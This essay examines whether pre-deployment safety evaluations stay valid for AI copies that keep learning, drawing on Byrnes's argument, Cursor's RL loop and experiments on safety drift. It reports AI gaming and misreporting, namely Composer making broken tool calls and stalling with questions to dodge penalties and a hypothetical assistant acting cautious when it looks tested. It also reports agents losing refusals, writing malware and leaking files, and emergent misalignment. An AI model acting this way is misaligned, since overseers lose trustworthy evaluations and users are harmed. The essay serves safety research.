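# Does a pre-deployment safety evaluation still hold for copies of an AI that keep learning?

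## What an evaluation vouches for, and what changes when copies learn

A pre-deployment safety evaluation is a set of tests that a developer or an outside body runs on an AI system before release. The tests cover both what the system can do, such as write working malware, and how it tends to behave, such as whether it refuses a stranger's request for malware. The results inform the decision about release and any assurance the developer then gives to customers and governments. Certifying a system means vouching, on stated evidence, that a stated safety claim about it holds under stated conditions.

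The tests take place at one moment, which has been good enough for most language models. A language model is a neural network, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. When training ends, the developer saves the weights as a checkpoint, tests it, and runs as many copies of it as demand requires. The weights don't change while the copies run, so engineers call the model frozen.

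Suppose instead that the copies keep learning from their work. An AI passes its tests, and its developer sends a thousand copies to different jobs, including one at a law firm, one in a hospital billing office and one on a team that looks for security holes. Six months later, each copy differs from the system that the evaluators tested and from the other copies. The developer still has a favourable test report, but it is far from clear how much the report shows about the copies now in use.

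### The argument behind an ordinary evaluation

Evaluators seldom spell out the reasoning that takes them from a test report to confidence in a product. Written out, it is short:

1. This checkpoint behaved acceptably on these tests.
2. The system in use is the same checkpoint.
3. Its uses resemble the tests.
4. So the system will behave acceptably in use.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that the system in use is the same checkpoint that was evaluated. If it is, testing one copy now provides evidence about how every copy will behave months later. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) calls this assumption "temporal and user invariance", meaning that the same input gives the same probabilities of possible outputs for any copy at any time. The paper writes those probabilities as p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z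 is the system's internal state, which includes everything that past experience can change. In a frozen model z stays at its starting value, so the probabilities vary only with x, and evaluators can learn about every copy by testing enough values of x on one of them.

The claim that uses resemble the tests was always weaker. A test suite is a small sample of what people will ask, and Pacchiardi and colleagues point to well-documented doubts about how far AI tests predict behaviour outside the test. So an evaluation of a frozen model was never a guarantee, but its faults did not change, and an evaluator who noticed a gap in the tests could fill it by testing the same model again.

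The test result remains true of the checkpoint, which did behave acceptably when tested. But as the copies learn, they are no longer identical to the checkpoint or to each other. Each copy now has its own z, shaped by its experience, and the evaluators sampled outputs only at the starting value. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the same failure from the perspective of a government testing institute. The institute receives, tests and reports on model M, but users then interact with M′, M″ and so on.

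The tests also become less representative of how a copy is used. A copy at a law firm sees mostly legal work, and its answers shape what its users ask next, so its inputs become less like the test inputs as its state changes too.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes six months of use of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. CodeBot passes its pre-release tests because it refuses to write malware and has only limited skill at exploiting known flaws. After release, it discusses vulnerabilities with security researchers, who have good reasons to ask, and gets better at exploiting them. Users also push back on refusals. Many of them are honest people in a hurry, but CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies users, so it starts to refuse less often. It may also learn to behave more cautiously when a query looks formal and systematic, like a test. Repeating the original tests would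 then make CodeBot look more cautious than it is in ordinary use.

The CodeBot story is hypothetical, but it shows how drift, a change in a copy's abilities or behaviour away from what the evaluators tested, can happen without an attack. Experiments are needed to find out how often and how far copies drift. Researchers have already measured losses of safety in learning agents, though some copies may well drift for the better.

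The story shows that the old conclusion needs another premise, that nothing this copy has learned has pushed its behaviour out of the acceptable range. Whether that is true depends on how the copy learns and what it has experienced, so even thorough tests of the starting checkpoint provide little evidence for it.

Retesting every copy after every lasting change would take about 180,000 evaluations in six months for a thousand copies that each change once a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user, and prefer to test where learning can lead. Developers also can't rely entirely on the monitors that watch a system's inputs, outputs and reasoning in use, because they calibrate those monitors on the released checkpoint too. In her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan argues that much of the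 training that makes models behave well also assumes a single static model.

### One upbringing, a thousand copies

The example of the thousand copies comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns and reasons by principles like those of the human brain. In an account last revised in March 2026, Byrnes assumes that any such system would learn continually, because brains do.

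His example is an AI that meets two expectations that seem to conflict: demand curves usually slope down, yet many studies find that a minimum wage does not cause unemployment. The AI reaches a subtler view that accounts for both. If a language model does this during training, its weights change, but in use the weights stay fixed and the subtler view exists only in the network's temporary activity as it processes the current text. A brain-like AI would run the same algorithm in both cases and keep the result each time. There would then be no basic line between training and deployment, and no natural point at which the product is finished and ready to be tested.

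One might expect such a system to do away with the big training run, since each copy could learn for itself. Byrnes thinks the economics would hardly change. Imagine that someone spends decades raising a child into a skilled adult and then acquires a machine that can duplicate the adult a thousand times. Nobody would raise the other 999 from birth. Each duplicate would need some training on the job, but nothing like the decades that went into the original. Developers of brain-like AGI would likewise pay for one long upbringing and spread the cost over many copies. (How long an upbringing, Byrnes finds very hard to say. He thinks it could be as short as weeks or months.)

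The problem comes from combining easy copying with continued learning. Easy copying gives a developer strong reason to test an AI once and release many copies, but those copies then change as they learn, which makes the original test result unreliable.

Byrnes argues that continual learning is bad for safety by comparing an AI to a president who, when sworn in, sincerely wants to serve the public and resist corruption. The president can try to guard against changing later, for example by giving an honest accountant the bank passwords or having a level-headed friend visit regularly, but such measures help only a little. An AI that is trying in good faith to behave well faces the same problem, because it could change over six months of new ideas and experiences. Byrnes regards it as an open question how anyone could be sure that the later version would still behave well.

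The comparison with a president somewhat understates what developers can do. Unlike voters, they can save a copy at deployment and later give the changed version the same interview a hundred times, with no memory of the earlier ones. Byrnes considers one use of this ability, giving a saved early version a veto over the later one, and thinks it is reasonable but not a complete solution.

Byrnes thinks AGI will need continual learning or something with similar effects, so he does not conclude that developers should avoid it. He argues that a conventional system has to solve the problem of making sense of new things twice, by changing its weights in training and by other means in use, while a continual learner has to solve it only once. This argument is suggestive at best, since engineers often solve a problem twice when each solution is easy. But his concern does not depend on AGI needing continual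 learning in the strict sense. He allows for other designs, and expects any that can grow in the same way to raise the same doubt about whether a safe system stays safe.

### What already learns in use

None of this has to wait for brain-like AGI. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort AI systems by what experience can change in them:

| Level | What experience changes | How long the change lasts | Use as of December 2026 |
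|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to last | The usual assumption behind evaluations |
| Within a session | The text the model is working from | Until the session ends | Wide |
| Stored memory | Notes, files and other stores outside the model | From session to session | Wide |
| Changed weights | The weights, or the design of the system itself | From session to session | Mostly research, with a few products |

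They count learning within a session as continual learning. Such learning changes behaviour, sometimes for the worse, but it is lost when the session ends, and the next session starts from the same system as before. The problem with the thousand copies comes from learning that lasts, so it is more useful to reserve the term continual learning for that, whether it is stored in notes or in weights.

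Stored memory is already common. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Two copies of Claude Code with identical weights but a year of different notes are slightly different systems.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would not count stored notes as continual learning, because someone can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. Worse, a model's safety training is stored in the same weights that new learning overwrites. These are good reasons to worry more about changes to weights, but they are weak reasons to leave memory out, because the evaluators tested the model without the notes. A note that a certain user is authorised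 to see exploit code could well lead the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, without any change to its weights.

Products whose weights change in use are rarer. In October 2026 Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described language models as largely static once deployed. Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, say that existing models cannot effectively transfer what they learn in context into their long-term parameters. Both works propose a "sleep" phase in which a model consolidates what it has taken in. If this worked, it would help evaluators, because they could re-assess a copy after each batch of learning and before the next day's work, a natural pause they would not have with a copy that learned continuously.

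The clearest example of weight changes in a live product is the coding tool Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its model Composer on users' reactions through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from live sessions and turns users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to catch regressions, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. With an earlier model, Tab, which suggests code, Cursor could release a checkpoint and gather enough user reactions for another round of training within two hours.

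The loop improved the product. In a trial on live users, Composer's edits remained in their projects 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But Composer also learned two ways to avoid being penalized. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, since it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Neither behaviour is dangerous, but both are changes that came from use, even though Cursor tests every checkpoint before release. Cursor found the habit of asking questions through monitoring.

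Composer's copies don't diverge, however. Cursor updates one shared model, and each checkpoint stays fixed until the next one replaces it. Test results for a checkpoint therefore still apply to the model in use, but only for a few hours, after which the next checkpoint needs its own test. A five-hour cycle may not leave enough time for thorough testing.

Companies have begun to go further, towards separate weights for separate users. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, the startup Engram trains models on each customer's information and combines what the weights hold with notes and document search. This seems to be the nearest thing on the market to Byrnes's thousand workers, though training a model for a customer is still some way from a copy that changes its own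 weights as it works.

### Whether notes will be enough

How much the copies will come to differ depends partly on whether an AI can learn a job from written notes or needs changes to its weights, a technical question that is still disputed.

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that copies should learn by keeping notes. Attempts to update a model's weights from its own work usually go wrong, either because the new learning overwrites the old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or because a day's work yields too little data for the model to learn much. Under the essay's proposal, a copy would end each task by recording a few short memories, which stay permanently in its context window (the text that a model can take in at once), and longer documentation, which it can look up.

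The essay uses some arithmetic to show that a context window has room for memories. If half of a million-token window is reserved for the current task, ten tasks a day that each leave 1,000 tokens of memories would fill the other half in 50 days. By then a new model is due, and it inherits the memories and compresses them. The essay admits that the numbers are made up, and they are pessimistic. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last well over a year. More importantly, the essay concedes that on this plan real gains in intelligence arrive only with the next model.

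Some evidence suggests that models get more out of notes when trained to use them. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company gave models a fixed set of good notes, then used reinforcement learning to teach the models to use them. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the trained models beat frontier models that had the same notes. Engram's business is training models on customers' knowledge, so it has an interest in this result. The result is still compatible with the case for notes, because *Prosaic Continual Learning* attributes the present weakness of notes to models' lack of skill in writing and using them, and proposes training that skill.

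Byrnes disagrees with this view of the problem. Notes keep track of information, but the learning he has in mind builds new understanding, as when a fifteen-year-old spends twenty years becoming a world expert, and storing information can't replace those years. He proposes training a language model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model would fail at tricky questions that go beyond the books. His reasoning is that a model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and eigenvectors make sense only to someone who already understands matrices. Since its weights never change, the model has to make sense of the books, and of any notes it writes for itself, from scratch on every pass.

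His critics reply that a model can get past this limit by writing down the conclusion of one pass for later passes to build on, so understanding can accumulate over thousands of steps. They add that training might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own needs, and that much valuable work, including AI research, may not require anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics. Byrnes is not persuaded, but he acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment, so both sides are relying on intuitions about what a fixed network can do with a long text.

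If Byrnes is right that notes cannot give a model new understanding, a frozen model with a year of notes cannot be vastly more capable than the model that evaluators tested. The original results about dangerous abilities would then keep much of their value. Results about behaviour might still stop holding, because a model needs no new understanding to refuse less often. If the defenders of notes are right, notes alone could give a copy abilities far beyond those tested. People could at least read the notes, compare them between copies and delete parts of them. This may become harder, since *Prosaic Continual Learning* warns that training models to keep their memories short could push them towards dense notes that people struggle to read.

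### Three things one can certify

Once the copies differ from the checkpoint, anyone who wants to certify them has to decide what the certificate covers. It could cover a fixed version, an individual copy for a limited term, or a procedure for making changes.

A fixed version is the easiest thing to certify. The evaluator tests a particular checkpoint, with particular settings and memory (usually none), and certifies that it meets the safety claim. One certificate covers every identical copy, so very little testing is needed per copy. The certificate stops applying to a copy once that copy changes in any lasting way. Ordinary AI evaluations work this way, and aviation authorities do the same when they approve an aircraft design.

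Pilots are certified differently. An examiner vouches for one person for a limited time, knowing that the person will keep changing. Applied to AI, this would mean giving each copy its own certificate with an expiry date. Without evidence about how fast such copies change, that date would be a guess. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests automatically re-evaluating a system once it has moved a set distance from its tested state, however long that takes, but concedes that mature measures of that distance do not exist. It also worries that a system that learns from everything will learn from its tests how to pass tests. Evaluators can partly address this by testing a duplicate of the copy and then deleting the duplicate.

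Certifying a procedure for making changes is more ambitious, because the certificate covers systems that do not exist yet. The claim is that any system the procedure produces from a stated kind of experience will stay within stated bounds. Medical device regulators do something similar with the predetermined change control plan, which they approve along with a device and which lists changes the maker may later make without a new application. For Cursor, the certificate would cover the five-hour loop: the rules that turn users' reactions into rewards, the tests before release, and the monitoring afterwards. Composer's two tricks illustrate the difficulty, because both came from flaws in the reward rules that the engineers fixed after Composer had learned to exploit them. Cursor could fix the rules once for all users because it has one model and tests it before each release. If a thousand copies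 each learned separately and went back to work the next day, the procedure would have to be safe without a shared model or a test before each update was used.

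## Experiments on agents that learn from their own work

The simplest way to measure how far a learning agent drifts is to give it a safety test, let it work and learn for a while, and then repeat the test. Researchers have done this repeatedly since 2025, mostly with language models connected to tools such as a browser or a code editor. They usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the agent carries out.

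### Notes from harmless work

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using seven models whose weights never changed. After each task, an agent condensed its actions and the feedback into a short note, and these stored notes held everything it learned. For each new task, the agent retrieved the most relevant notes, usually three, and the model worked from the task and those notes together.

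The team compared two published designs. Agent Workflow Memory extracts routines from a fixed batch of past tasks to build its memory and does not update it afterwards. ReasoningBank adds to its memory after every task and keeps lessons from both failures and successes. For Agent Workflow Memory, the web agents learned from 812 harmless tasks on working websites, such as shops and forums, and the household agents learned from 269 harmless chores in a simulated home. The safety tests were 100 harmful browser tasks (BrowserART), 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench and 269 hazardous household instructions (SafeAgentBench).

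Attack success rates before and after learning with Agent Workflow Memory, in percent:

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
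| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 figures rose, by between 1.8 and 14 points. Some of the smaller rises could be noise (Claude's rise on BrowserART is a difference of six tasks), but chance is unlikely to explain why all 21 rose.

Long prompts can make models perform worse regardless of content, so the researchers also replaced the notes with padding of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser tasks before learning, 51% with ReasoningBank's notes and 38% with padding. The content of the notes therefore caused nearly all of the rise.

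Annotators then examined cases in which the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In one case, the agent was told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved advice about activating key components and breaking a task into steps, then planned the whole task without objecting. Notes on finished chores contain plenty of advice about how to proceed but almost none about when to stop. Retrieving more of them made the agents less safe, although each note was harmless.

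Formatting was a less obvious cause. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the notes mainly helped the agent produce a properly structured plan, which it had failed to do before. Those agents had looked safe partly because their plans were badly structured, and a good test score that depends on such mistakes will not last once a copy gets better at its job.

With ReasoningBank, the attack success rate climbed early and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as continued decline in safety. But three points is about 20 of 657 cases, and the curve fluctuates, so the run is better evidence that the lost safety does not return on its own than that the loss keeps growing. Because the rate climbs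 early, a copy first retested after six months could have spent nearly all of that time in its less safe state.

Real users will sometimes make harmful requests, so the team also added experience from 50 harmful tasks. When the notes recorded only how the agent had completed those tasks, safety fell further. Notes of refusals kept the attack success rate down, even when mixed with notes of completed harmful tasks. However, the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, a problem known as over-refusal. A re-assessment with only harmful requests would have missed the over-refusal.

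### Weights, memory, tools and workflow

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads an agent into unintended harmful behaviour. They looked for it in four parts of an agent: its weights, its memory, the tools it makes or adopts, and the workflow that coordinates its steps. The table gives some of their before-and-after results.

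| What changed | Model and learning method | Amount of learning | Safety measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Absolute-Zero | Finished public model | Safe answers, HarmBench | 70.5% | 63.5% |
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Absolute-Zero | Finished public model | Refusals to write malware, RedCode-Gen | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | UI-TARS-7B, SEAgent | Finished public model | Unsafe actions completed, RiOSWorld | 39.5% | 55.3% |
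| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B, SE-Agent | Three rounds of software repair | Refusals to write malware, RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B, AFlow | 20 rounds of optimization | Refusals to write malware, RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% |

In Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between setting coding problems and solving them, and a program checks the answers. Shao and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 models on three general safety tests, and the share of safe answers fell after this training in all 12 comparisons, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points. Safety fell even when the self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a separate 200-step run, tested every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Two of the four models started as base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, so they had less safety training to lose than a released product would.

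SEAgent learns to operate a computer by focusing on its recent failures. After this training, it fell for phishing websites in 71.4% of test cases, up from 18.2%. It also began carrying out requests it had previously refused, such as inserting a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. Although the agent became much less safe overall, its rate of unsafe actions in the CAPTCHA category fell from 44.4% to 12.5%.

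The memory experiment in the table used a much larger model and ordinary software repairs, yet the agent's refusals still fell by almost half. The agent wrote successful malware in 20.6% of cases, up from 0.6%. In another quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

Another memory experiment followed a simulated customer-service agent through 100 rounds, with ten test questions every ten rounds. The agent's safety held steady until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had just granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. Ten questions is a very small test, but the timing is worrying. A copy could pass a re-assessment at round 50 and fail at round 60 because of one customer the other copies never met.

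The tool experiments, by contrast, found serious security failures that are weak evidence of drift, because the models probably had these flaws from the start. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent first did a harmless job, for which it could write a tool, and then a similar job in which security mattered, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in the second job 65.5% of the time on average. When the team offered agents public code projects with malicious code hidden inside, the best model refused only 7.3% of them. Evaluators could find these flaws before release by giving a frozen model two related tasks in a row.

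AFlow rewrites the program that calls a model without changing the model itself. The program began as a single call and, after 20 rounds of optimization on coding problems, generated three answers and chose the best. This seemingly harmless selection step favoured the most complete answer, which for a malware request was working malware. The attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

Simple fixes restored some of the lost safety. Extra safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before it began to learn. Telling the software-repair agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

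### When the experience is harmful

A deployed agent will learn some of its lessons from people who mean harm. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that save what they learn as skills, which are written procedures for later use. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up an automatic script that sends local configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts, a request that is safe when the agent doesn't have the saved skill. With the skill, the agent follows it and leaks that person's files.

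The team tested 21 combinations of four agents, all based on the model MiniMax-M2.7, and various methods for learning skills. Each of the 25 test sequences had nine malicious tasks, nine related harmless ones and then three harmless tasks in a new session, where the agent kept only its skills. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 went on to cause harm in the new session. In the two combinations that the team studied more closely, the rate of harm in the new session reached 35.3% after three malicious tasks and rose only to 41.3% after nine.

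When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues found that harmless experience was enough to reduce safety, but they tested for a different failure. They made harmful requests after the learning, while Mao's team made innocent ones. Together, the results suggest that harmless work makes an agent more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that malicious work can make it do harm without being asked. A re-assessment would need to test for both failures.

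In one agent, checking skills both when the agent wrote them and when it reused them cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 53.3% to 40.7%. With an added check that each repaired skill was still useful, harm was 5.3% and the agent completed 52.0% of harmless tasks.

### Narrow training, broad change

The agents described so far changed mostly in ways related to their work, but training on one narrow task can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned language models (trained them further) on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

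*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this change from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training. An affected model can still refuse a direct request for something harmful, yet give disturbing answers to open-ended questions about power or society. Most of the tests described above count refusals or completed harmful requests, so they could miss this kind of drift.

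Later work found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. It can appear even when training adjusts only a rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to the weights. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports it after reinforcement learning and in models without safety training.

The leading explanation is that models learn to represent many kinds of character from human writing, and that narrow training strengthens some of the nastier ones. This would explain why a small amount of training can change a model's behavior so much. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this explanation in four open models by turning up or down internal features associated with such characters. Turning up a single feature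 made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought them back almost to normal. The team traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also concludes that the training draws on characters already present in the model.

The effect is uneven and may be partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found large differences between test questions, and could use a model's internal activity before narrow training to predict its scores afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether the broad change is surprising, given how the original model represents the training data. A small amount of benign training data, even on unrelated subjects, can reverse the misalignment,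 but some researchers now argue that both the effect and its repair are less robust than the first reports suggested.

How much this matters for learning copies depends on where their training data come from. Shao and colleagues note that researchers deliberately chose the bad examples in emergent misalignment experiments, whereas a self-improving agent generates its own experience. The difference is real, but I would not rely on it heavily, because a coding copy whose users keep accepting quick, insecure fixes could build up much the same training set by itself.

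### Where safety held

Learning does not always make a model less safe. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, where a program can check whether an answer is right. After this training, Qwen2.5 models' average rate of harmful answers on five sets of harmful prompts fell by about 3 points. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions, the rate rose by about 25 points, even though the examples were about mathematics.

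Their theory suggests why the reward matters. Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in several ways, and each way r has a probability g(r) of being correct and s(r) of being safe. The training rewards correct answers and penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, with a penalty of strength β. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each r by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescales the total to one. It follows that:

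change in average safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

Both the covariance and the average are taken over the original model's responses. If correctness and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and training leaves safety unchanged. If the successful responses tend to be the unsafe ones, safety falls. The two could well be unrelated for a mathematics problem, but not for an agent whose reward depends on finishing whatever a user asks, because a refusal never finishes the task. The formula doesn't strictly apply to agents that learn from notes, but the same pressure appears in the candle example. The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it can't be used to rule out the spillover between subjects seen in emergent misalignment.

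The models also differed in ways the average doesn't show. On the largest set of prompts, one mathematics model's rate of harmful answers fell from 62.6% to 38.0%. The rate for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the safest model at the start, rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, though it changed little on the other four sets. A developer would be more likely to release a model like the second one.

Absolute-Zero also trains Qwen2.5 models on problems with checkable answers, yet its models became less safe. This could be because the models set their own problems, or because of details of the training or the tests. Checkable rewards may help keep a model safe, but they are not enough on their own.

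An agent can appear stable because it failed to learn or didn't use what it learned. SkillOpt, one of the methods that Mao and colleagues tested, caused no harm in the new session on any agent, but on one agent it had written unsafe skills that the agent never retrieved. Models also differ in how they change within a single session. In the long coding sessions of *ContextEcho* (2026), some models began to lose their usual assistant manner almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one barely changed.

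### Screening updates before saving them

A developer could let an agent propose changes to itself but save only those that pass a test. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how well this works for agents that learn to trade in simulated markets. The model's weights stayed fixed, and each agent had five chances to revise its saved skills.

At each opportunity, the agent proposed and tried out candidate revisions, and an acceptance rule either saved one or kept the current version. The researchers then tested every candidate on trading episodes that had played no part in the choice. They compared an open rule with a stricter one that required a candidate to improve without doing worse on earlier cases.

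| Measure | Open rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Screening agreed with results on unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Accepted updates that improved unseen performance | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better candidates missed | 0.0% | 16.5% |

The stricter rule halved the harmful updates, but mainly by accepting far fewer updates overall, so it also missed more good ones. It was no better at predicting which updates would work. Still, agents under the stricter rule did better on unseen episodes, especially when market conditions changed, and forgot less of what they had learned earlier.

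These figures measure trading skill, not safety. Markets are noisy, so screening might agree with later results more often in other kinds of work. But the experiment is a reason not to treat a pre-update test as proof that the update is good. Even an accurate screen could let through a long series of updates that each do too little harm to fail it.

### How far copies drift apart

Studying the thousand copies requires a different experiment, in which researchers start several copies from one checkpoint, give them different jobs, repeat the same safety test on each and report how much the results vary. No one appears to have published such an experiment. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence even on how single agents fare when they resume learning after a repair.

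A few experiments come close to testing agents that learn from their own work. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave the same models different memories of a user's personality, such as impatience or a taste for risk. The memories were irrelevant to the tasks but still affected the settings the agents chose when using tools. Across eight models, choices got worse in 38% to 83% of cases with these memories, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral ones. But the researchers designed the memories to cause problems, so ordinary notes may well have smaller effects.

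*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to an experiment on copies. It compares matched clones that talk to each other with those that do not. After 30 rounds of conversation, the talking clones' answers to a short personality questionnaire had shifted by about one standard deviation, although the questions were unrelated to the conversation. However, the clones did not have separate jobs, and the questionnaire did not test safety.

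The trading experiments measure how much results vary, but for skill rather than safety. Lin and colleagues followed agents along many different sequences of tasks and checked whether they kept an early skill while learning others. With SkillOpt, performance fell on about 21% of the sequences, slightly fewer than for an agent that learned nothing, but the falls were much larger. The average loss was 1.5 points on the benchmark's scale, while the worst tenth of sequences lost 12.7 on average, compared with 7.5 for the agent that did not learn. If safety varies in the same way, a reassuring average could hide a few copies that have changed badly.

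### From these agents to brain-like AGI

All of these agents are built on language models. A brain-like AGI would use a learning algorithm that nobody has built yet, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how fast it would drift.

Some of the causes may be specific to language models. Emergent misalignment seems to depend on characters learned from human writing, which a system that learned mainly from its own experience might not have. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is often shallow and easily eroded because developers add it late. An AGI with motives built in from the start might avoid that weakness, though it could have others.

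The pressure to finish tasks is more general. Any system that learns from success at work will tend to get more practice at doing tasks than at declining them, unless its designers also reward it for declining when it should. Any learner can also draw the wrong lesson from a mistake that earns praise, as the customer-service agent did with refunds. Both are good reasons to expect some drift in a brain-like AGI too.

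Byrnes worries mainly that a learning agent's goals might change, just as his president might remember every rule against corruption and still come to want different things. None of the experiments tested whether an agent's goals changed as it came to understand the world better. They mostly measured refusals, unsafe actions and task performance, over at most several hundred tasks. An agent's refusals and its goals could each change without the other changing.

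## Medical devices whose algorithms change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medical software may go on sale, including AI that reads scans, raises alarms in intensive care and recommends ventilator settings. Such software could keep improving after approval by learning from new patients' data, but the version in use would then differ from the one the FDA assessed. Since 2019 the FDA has been developing a way to approve some changes in advance, called the predetermined change control plan.

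### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The starting point was the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. It defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan may get different readings in March and June.

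The FDA splits adaptation into two stages. In the first, the algorithm learns, for example from new cases added to its training data. In the second, the update, the new version goes into use. The new version can be tested between the two stages. Cursor's five-hour cycle has a gap between learning and updating, but a copy that changes its own weights as it works has none unless its developer builds one in.

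By 2019 the FDA had authorised several AI devices, but typically only ones with "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use. A maker who wanted to change the algorithm significantly would probably have to apply again. The agency conceded that its traditional system was not designed for software that adapts. It was already considering devices that would adapt to a hospital's own patients, and even to a particular physician's preferences.

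However, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of European device law, warns that even a locked algorithm gradually loses accuracy as patients, equipment and clinical practice change. A certificate for a fixed version can therefore become outdated even if the version never changes. This gives regulators a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to allow updates.

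In 2019 the FDA thought it might need new legal powers to carry out its proposal. Congress granted them in December 2022 with a law that lets a maker change a device without a new application if the change is consistent with a plan the agency has already authorised. The FDA published draft guidance on these plans in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024. It reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The FDA's summary of the 2025 edition lists the same three parts of a plan.

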